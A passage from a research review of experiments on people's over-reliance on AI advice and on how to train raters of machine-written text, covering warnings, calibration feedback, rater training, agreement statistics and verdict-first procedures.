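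On the ten samples with wrong advice, the error rate was 13% in the group that read "20% wrong", 20% in the group that read "80% correct", and 29% in the uninformed group. On the other 50 samples, all three groups made errors only 1% to 2% of the time. The warning reduced over-reliance with almost no increase in under-reliance. The d′ rises from about 2.8 in the uninformed group to 3.3 in the group that read "20% wrong", so these students were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

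The difference between the group told mainly about the AI's errors and the group told mainly about its accuracy was not statistically significant, although Vicente and Matute's headline claim is that stressing errors worked better. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group only in the second half of the samples with wrong advice, by which point the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more.

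The uninformed group followed the AI more than the informed groups did, even though they had apparently noticed about how often it was wrong. Afterwards, they estimated that it had erred 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate.

In two further experiments, with 198 and 243 people, a general message that AI systems can make errors and be biased also gave some protection. But in the last experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

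The task probably explains why a warning helped here and not in the trial by Peters and Scharlau. A warning can make people check the AI's suggestions, but checking helps them tell right suggestions from wrong ones only if they can see the errors. Here, anyone who looked carefully at the samples could see which colour was in the majority. In a similar experiment, medical students working without AI misclassified only 1% of the samples on which the AI was wrong. So a student who looked again would nearly always find the right answer, and checking correct suggestions would do no harm. Peters and Scharlau's participants were wrong about a third of the images when they worked alone, so they often could not tell whether the AI was right even after a second look.

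### Trained and untrained groups compared

In each cell with two figures, the trained or warned group comes first and the comparison group second.

| Trial | Training | Task | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, 36 pupils | Four-minute text | Maths puzzles | 49% / 56% | 37% / 19% | About 40% / 47% (estimated) |
| Clerc and colleagues, 116 pupils | Two-hour class | Science problems | 52% / 67% (poor prompts accepted) | 26% / 21% (good prompts rejected) | 57% / 51% of marks |
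| Peters and Scharlau, 131 adults | Advice to stay cautious | Classifying images | 44% / 46% | 15% / 14% | 79% / 79% |
| Kupfer and colleagues, 61 of 93 adults | Warning about errors | Choosing applicants | Not reported | Not reported | 88% / 82%, then 88% / 89% |
| Vicente and Matute, 123 of 175 students | "20% are wrong" | Tissue samples | 13% / 29% | 2% / 1% | 96.5% / 94.2% |

Only Clerc and colleagues tested people on a later day, and they waited just two days. In the other four trials, people received the lesson or warning immediately before the task, so the results show how people behave with the message fresh in mind, but not whether they retain it. That is enough if a developer can repeat the message at the start of every shift. However, people may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and none of these trials lasted long enough to test this.

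In the trial by Puppart and Aru, half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, so the pupils had many chances to benefit from being suspicious. By the estimate above, their suspicion still lowered their scores. If 90% of the answers had been right, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their scores by about 16 points.

### Practice with feedback

People can learn about the AI from lessons and warnings, but practice can also teach them how often their own judgments are right. This matters because whether a person should accept a suggestion depends on how likely she is to be right without it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a rater is right on 60% of the verdicts that she calls 90% certain. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right only a third of the time when they disagree on one of these verdicts. If she had known her true accuracy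 on these verdicts, she would have sided with the AI. Overconfidence therefore leads people to rely on the AI too little, and underconfidence leads them to rely on it too much.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) took up this idea in *Are You Really Sure?*, where they tried three ways of bringing people's confidence into line with their accuracy:

- **Thinking the opposite.** Before settling on a confidence rating, a person considers why her answer might be wrong, much as in the written exercise by Koriat and colleagues.
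- **Thinking in bets.** She treats her confidence as a stake that she could win or lose, which makes an exaggerated rating feel costly.
- **Feedback on calibration.** She sees how her confidence has compared with her accuracy so far.

Ma and colleagues compared how the three methods affected people's confidence and what people thought of using them. They tested the effect on reliance in a separate experiment, so the study does not rank all three by how well they prevent over-reliance. Calibrating people's confidence improved the joint accuracy of person and AI, and made reliance more rational in some respects but not all.

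A person can learn to rely on AI better by keeping her own verdict on items where she is usually right and deferring on the rest, even if she gets no better at finding errors in the AI's answers. This would raise her d′ if she can tell the two kinds of items apart. But calibration training without AI has mostly changed people's overall confidence, which does not help them tell these items apart.

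In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice. Some of them also took a tutorial that showed how their performance compared with their own estimate of it. People who had overestimated themselves tended to reject too much of the AI's advice. After the tutorial, they assessed themselves more accurately and relied on the advice more appropriately. But the tutorial could make reliance less appropriate among people who had underestimated themselves, possibly because they learned they were better than they had thought and then rejected advice they should have taken.

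Averaging the results for both kinds of people could hide these opposite effects. A developer would do better to measure each rater's confidence and accuracy first and give the feedback mainly to those who overrate themselves. These raters may well be the majority, since people in the Aalto University study overrated their performance when they used AI.

The classic way to train people against over-reliance is to let them experience the aid's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. In a later test, those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice than the others did, though still not all of it. More checking does not always lead to better decisions, as the trial with the applicants'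 dashboard showed, and 24 people are too few to measure how often each group accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Kupfer and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that experiencing failures affects people more than hearing about them. But experience alone may not be enough. In the trial by Peters and Scharlau, all participants received a long run of bad advice and noticed it, since their trust in the AI fell. (The abstract reports a rise in trust, but the results show a fall, as does a summary by TRR 318, the research project behind the study.) When the advice improved again, people classified the images exactly as well as they had before the bad run. Nobody had told them which advice was wrong. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start of the emissions task also got no feedback, and they did not learn from the errors either.

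Kupfer and colleagues therefore propose putting deliberate errors into a working system and pointing them out whenever a person misses one. Raters would see items with planted errors in their daily work, each followed by the right answer. This would give them feedback on the same kind of output they rate, often enough that they remember the lesson. The feedback would also need to cover correct suggestions that they reject, or it would teach them to be too suspicious.

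All these studies of practice are from before 2025, when people used different AI systems, which made different errors from today's. The newer trials tested lessons and warnings, or looked at what people learn from an AI's suggestions when they get no feedback.

### When the AI does the teaching

People can pick up an AI system's mistakes by working with it. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave the tissue task to 86 medical students. Half classified the first 60 samples with the AI's recommendations, which were again wrong for every sample with 40% dark cells. The other half had no AI. Both groups then classified 25 more samples unaided.

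Students who worked with the AI misclassified 35% of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 1% for students without it. After the researchers removed the AI, the first group still misclassified 26% of such samples, and the second group 1%. The error also spread to samples that were half dark and half light, which had no right answer. Students who had worked with the AI put 76% of these into the category that its error favoured, while the other students put 39% there.

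The students knew the correct rule, had practised it with feedback and could apply it almost perfectly, yet many of them learned a different rule from the AI, although nobody had told them to learn from it. Vicente and Matute had found the same pattern in an earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which compared 100 people assisted by AI with 99 unassisted people. The assisted group's errors fell after the AI was removed but did not disappear.

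The medical students who had worked with the AI also made slightly fewer errors on all the other samples, by at most two percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that an accurate system can teach good habits. However, the analysis seems to have treated every verdict as independent, although each student gave many, so this small gain is uncertain. The inherited error is far too large to be explained by how the verdicts were counted.

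Students classified the unaided samples immediately after the assisted ones, so the experiment shows that the error persisted without the advice, but not how long it would last. Students also never learned which of their verdicts were wrong, and regular feedback might have corrected the false rule before it became established. It is unclear whether warnings protected students. In the 2026 experiment, those who had read "20% wrong" later misclassified 7% of the critical samples without the AI, compared with 19% in the uninformed group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The warning also made no clear difference on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

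This complicates both training raters and testing whether the training worked. New raters who practise with AI suggestions switched on may learn the system's systematic errors, unless they are shown the correct answers to the practice items. A common safeguard against anchoring is to ask raters to record a verdict before they see the suggestion, but this would not remove an error they had already learned. Their first verdict would match the AI's. Measuring weight of advice could not reveal the problem, because the formula excludes items on which the rater and the AI agree from the start. A developer might then take the agreement as independent confirmation that the AI was right.

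## Training people who rate machine-written text

Most people in the trials with AI advice were solving puzzles or sorting pictures, not rating a chatbot's work. People who do rate such work usually get some training first, mainly so that they all apply a scoring guide in the same way. Few studies have tested whether this training also makes their judgments more accurate or their confidence more realistic.

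### The usual training

*SafeTutors* (2026), a test of how safely AI tutors teach, describes a fairly complete training process for raters. Raters read guidelines that define 11 categories of risk. For each category, they study one safe response, one unsafe response and one borderline case, with the reasons for each label. They then label 15 or 30 responses on their own and discuss their disagreements as a group. Only people who match at least 80% of the reference labels go on to the actual labeling.

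Other projects use different training steps. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, raters had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. The researchers checked the raters' speed and agreement after every batch, and had other people redo about 360 responses from raters who failed. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters first scored the same ten responses from 0 to 3 and discussed any gap of two points or more. Some employers mix items with known answers into ordinary work and tell raters afterwards whether they were right.

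Many projects may do much less to train raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined recent conference papers in which people had judged long machine-written texts. Only about half included the guidelines for raters, though some of the others may have had unpublished guidelines.

Besides anchoring and overconfidence, this training addresses inconsistency, which is giving different scores to work of the same quality. A rater may apply the guide differently from her colleagues, or differently from one day to the next. The table lists the likely effects of each step, inferred from the experiments on anchoring, confidence and AI advice.

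| Step | Anchoring | Overconfidence | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Little effect, even with a warning about AI scores | Little effect | Less, where the rules were unclear |
| Scored examples | Little effect on the pull of AI scores | Could go either way | Less, because raters share a scale |
| Qualifying test | Screens out people who follow wrong suggestions, if the test has any | Little effect unless people see their results | Screens out erratic raters |
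| Known-answer items with feedback | Less, if some items carry wrong suggestions | Less, if raters also state their confidence | Less |
| Group discussion | May add a new anchor | May rise, if agreement feels like proof | Less |

In a group discussion, the first score someone announces becomes the new anchor, especially if that person is senior. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), another study of AI tutors, avoided this problem in its final data. Its three raters refined the scoring guide over four workshops, but the study reports the labels they gave independently after the guide was final.

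None of these descriptions mentions practice with wrong AI suggestions. When researchers worry about anchoring, they tend to hide the AI's verdict. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people scored recordings of voice assistants without seeing the scores from the AI judge being tested. Hiding the verdict makes sense when the human scores are used to check the AI, but it isn't possible when the job is to correct the AI's labels.

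### Telling machine text from human text

The question of whether a person or a machine wrote a passage has a definite answer, so researchers can measure raters' accuracy directly. Some developers have also used this question to test the quality of machine text, on the theory that good machine text should pass for human.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers to judge five passages each. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes, written either by people or by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Untrained workers did no better than a coin toss. The researchers then tried three quick kinds of training, each with 390 new people:

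- **Instructions** told them to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
- **Examples** gave them three practice passages, each followed by the right answer and an explanation.
- **Comparison** used the same passages, each beside a passage from the other source with the same opening.

| Training | Correct | "Definitely" answers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
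| None | 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% | $1.25 |
| Examples | 55% | 65% | $1.75 |
| Comparison | 53% | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the examples made a statistically significant difference overall, and their effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Clark and colleagues tested the untrained group first and recruited the trained groups later, so part of the small gain could come from differences between the people in each group.

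The examples raised confidence more than accuracy. People rated each passage as "definitely" or "possibly" human or machine-written, and the share of "definitely" answers rose by about 15 percentage points while accuracy rose by 5. Since 65% of answers were "definite" and only 55% of all answers were correct, at least 10 in every 65 definite answers were wrong. The real number was probably far higher, because that minimum assumes that every "possibly" answer was wrong. Three practice items can make people feel that they know what to look for without showing them how often they are mistaken.

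The examples did change what people looked at. Comments about a passage's content rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons the researchers coded, and comments about its form fell from 47% to 33%. Clark and colleagues regard this as progress, since GPT-3 made few grammatical errors but many errors of fact and sense.

Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, gave people much more practice. Their game shows a passage one sentence at a time, starting with human writing and usually switching to a language model's, and the player has to say when the switch happens. After each round, the game reveals who wrote every sentence. The players were students in two sections of a university course on AI. One section got basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit. The other got a detailed guide to the models' typical errors, with annotated examples, and earned credit in proportion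 to the points they scored.

Students in the section with the guide improved as they played (the correlation between rounds played and score was 0.42), but students in the other section did not (−0.06). Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was not enough. The guide, the incentive or both could explain the gap, as could differences between the students in the two sections. In an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score, but the most motivated players were probably also the most likely to read it.

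Players could also have raised their scores by learning to wait a little longer before guessing, without getting better at recognising machine text. They got five points for naming the exact sentence where the machine text began, one point less for each sentence of delay, and nothing for guessing too early. Dugan and colleagues removed players who had exploited this rule by always choosing the last sentence, but a milder version of the habit would be hard to detect.

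The game used GPT-2 and CTRL, two models from 2019 that made more obvious mistakes than GPT-3 did. A newer trial used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now also out of date. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to judge pairs of short passages with or without feedback. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of a text, and the other was GPT-4o's. Participants each judged 17 pairs and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. Those in the feedback group were told the right answer after every pair, without any explanation.

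The feedback group got 65.1% right and the other group got 55.4%. The feedback group improved as it went along, so its accuracy by the end was probably above 65.1%.

Mean confidence was almost the same in both groups (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without), but people without feedback were less accurate the more confident they felt, and they did worse than chance when they gave the highest confidence rating. People with feedback were most accurate when they were most confident, although the upward trend in accuracy across the whole scale was not quite significant. The difference between the two groups' trends is about three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

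This is a better result than most of the older calibration training achieved. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, who saw only summaries, learned to give lower confidence estimates. Milička and colleagues' participants stayed as confident as before, but the answers they were confident in were better. Feedback on each item may make this possible, as it seemed to in Baranski and Petrusic's work on visual comparisons. However, the 7-point scale does not record probabilities, so it cannot show how overconfident either group was in percentage points.

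Much of what people learned seems to have been to rely less on a bad rule. They tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, but they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Always following this rule would have given the right answer about 30% of the time. People with feedback relied on it less, though they didn't abandon it.

It is unclear how well this skill would carry over to other models or settings. Everyone practised on text from one model, GPT-4o, in a setting that makes its output as predictable as possible. In the published sample pair, the mushroom expert written by GPT-4o starts one sentence after another with "I love". People may have learned to spot patterns like this one, which might not appear in another model's text. The trial also ended after one session, so it did not test whether the skill lasts.

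People may learn more from long experience than from a short course. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five frequent users of language models identified machine-written articles very accurately without special training. Non-experts were close to chance but nearly as confident (an average rating of 4.03, against 4.39 for the experts). However, the group of frequent users was small, and Milička and colleagues found no advantage for people who used AI more often. People may learn things from writing with AI that they don't learn from looking up facts with it, or these five may have been unusually good.

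### Learning a shared standard

Raters have to judge whether an answer is helpful, accurate or kind much more often than they have to recognise a machine's style. For many of these judgements, the nearest thing to a right answer is what experts would say.

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, report one of the few before-and-after measurements of training people to rate machine-written text. They studied whether chatbots that give emotional support encourage people to think for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote a scoring guide with 20 items, such as how directive a reply is and whether its empathy is accurate. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology scored a set of replies, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then scored another set.

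Six of the seven reviewers agreed with the experts more often after the workshop, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh agreed less often, and the researchers dropped her from the panel. They write that the improvement of all six remaining reviewers confirms that the training worked, but the improvement was unanimous partly because they had removed the one who got worse. If each reviewer's agreement had been equally likely to rise or fall, it would have risen for six or more of the seven about 6% of the time. The true chance of a misleading result is higher, because an easier second set would have raised everyone's agreement, and no untrained group scored both sets to rule this out.

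The training, which consisted of induction and workshops, took 15 of the project's 218 hours of human work and cost $1,500 of $10,528, so even a modest gain might be worth the money. Badawi and colleagues measured how well the reviewers agreed with the experts and with each other, but not how sure the reviewers were of their scores.

Psychologists have much more evidence about similar training for managers who rate employees. In frame-of-reference training, the trainer defines each quality to be rated and describes what poor, average and excellent performance looks like. Trainees then rate recorded or written examples, and the trainer tells them what scores experts gave and why. This is meant to get trainees to use a common standard instead of their own.

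*Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early experiments and found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more studies and found an improvement of 0.50. On the lower figure, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. That is a large improvement for a short course, and larger than most of the effects on confidence or AI advice. But "accurate" in these studies generally means close to the experts' scores, so the training teaches raters the experts' standard, including any errors in it.

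In an older approach that gave worse results, trainers warned managers about typical errors such as leniency (scoring everyone too high) and the halo effect (letting one good quality raise the scores for all the others). Bernardin and Pence (1980), in *Effects of Rater Training*, found that people trained this way showed less of both errors but rated less accurately. The trainees had learned what a set of ratings should look like. If an employee deserves a 6 for punctuality, courtesy and skill, a rater who spreads out her scores to avoid a halo will get some of them wrong.

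A course on anchoring could repeat this mistake if it led raters to take a point off every answer that an AI had scored, good or bad. Frame-of-reference training avoids the problem because it teaches raters a standard to apply rather than an error to avoid. It might not reduce anchoring, since a rater who knows the standard may still look at the AI's score first, but she would also have the standard to compare the answer with.

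### When raters agree on a mistake

Researchers often judge rater training by agreement, because agreement needs no right answers. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. When Mei and colleagues trained three people to code research papers, the three matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, but the kappa was only 0.51 because some of those matches would be expected by chance.

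Suppose three raters check 100 chatbot answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong. Before training, each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, so any two agree on about 58 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.16. Their course then teaches them to trust answers that cite a source. Of the 100 answers, 35 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones cite a source.

| | Before training | After training |
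|---|---|---|
| Each rater's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the majority verdict | 78% | 70% |

The course increased agreement between raters, the usual measure of success, but it made no rater more accurate and made the final labels worse. Before the course, two raters could outvote a third who had made a mistake. Afterwards, all three made the same mistakes, so the second and third ratings added no information. Beck and colleagues pointed out that a shared AI suggestion can have the same effect.

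The rule about readable passages shows that people do share misleading cues. *GANDR* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written legal answers, contains a possible example among people who rate chatbots. Two raters scored 120 answers from 1 to 5 without seeing an AI judge's scores, and agreed with each other almost perfectly (a weighted kappa of 0.979). But they both gave a 5 to every answer that the judge had given a 4. They may have understood the scoring guide better than the judge did, or they may have shared a habit of rounding up. Their agreement is consistent with either explanation, and the difference between their scores and the judge's did not affect which answers passed in this study.

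Low agreement between raters is more informative than high agreement, because when two raters give different yes-or-no verdicts on an item, one of them must be wrong. Two raters who disagree on 42% of items therefore cannot average more than 79% accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight people with brief instructions judged whether AI predictions matched later papers. Their kappa was only 0.135, so the paper is right to treat their labels with caution. Raising such low agreement is worthwhile, but only a test on items with known answers can show whether accuracy has risen too.

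Clark and colleagues found that the groups that agreed more were not more accurate. In the game by Dugan and colleagues, however, the best tenth of players agreed with one another more than players in general did (0.40 against 0.25 on a scale similar to kappa). Skilled people tend to agree because they are following good evidence, so agreement often accompanies skill but doesn't prove it.

### A verdict before the suggestion

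A developer can also change the order of the rater's work instead of training her. In a verdict-first procedure, the rater records her own answer before seeing the AI's, and may then revise it. She doesn't need to remember a lesson or notice an anchor, the two points where training on general problems is most likely to fail.

The direct evidence is limited. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists, some of whom judged X-rays with an AI system's reading in view while others gave a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often and found its readings less helpful. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an undated article on the University of New Hampshire's computer science site, cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in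 which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong.

Raters who agree less with the AI are not necessarily more accurate. A radiologist who has committed herself to a diagnosis may be reluctant to give it up, and would then reject good advice along with bad. The procedure doesn't remove the AI's influence either. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study had all made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and still seemed to give the AI's figures considerable weight. The procedure also can't undo errors that a rater has already learned from the AI.

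The obvious drawback is the extra time. Bach and colleagues showed six Danish eye specialists a prototype with three remedies for anchoring, including one that asked them to justify their decisions and one that asked them to consider the opposite. The specialists accepted that anchoring was a danger, but many worried that the extra steps would slow them down, and some doubted that their diagnoses could improve. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time between their two groups, perhaps because a radiologist has to study the X-ray in either case. A rater who would otherwise glance at a long answer and approve the AI's score could be slowed down much more.

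Rating without help is also hard. The New Hampshire article points out that people struggle to sum up a long answer in one number and change their criteria as they see more answers. It recommends that experts decide which facts a good answer must contain and that an AI system look for those facts in each answer. Raters would then have no overall AI score to anchor on, but they would depend on the system to find the facts correctly.

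A developer could save time by using verdict-first rating on only a random sample of answers. If rating an answer from scratch takes three minutes and checking an AI score takes one, verdict-first rating of 100 answers would take at least 300 minutes, compared with 100 for checking the AI's scores. Using it on ten of the answers would bring the total to about 120. The sample would also help to measure anchoring. If raters' first verdicts agree with the AI's 70% of the time, but 85% of the time when they see its score at the start, seeing the score first changes about 15 verdicts in every 100. Items with known answers would show how many of those changes are mistakes.

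None of these studies compared a verdict-first procedure with training. A fair comparison would need four groups of raters, given training, the procedure, both or neither. All four would rate the same mix of right and wrong AI suggestions, then rate them again some weeks later. The group given both matters most, because a first verdict protects a rater only if it is good, and training in the scoring standard could improve it.
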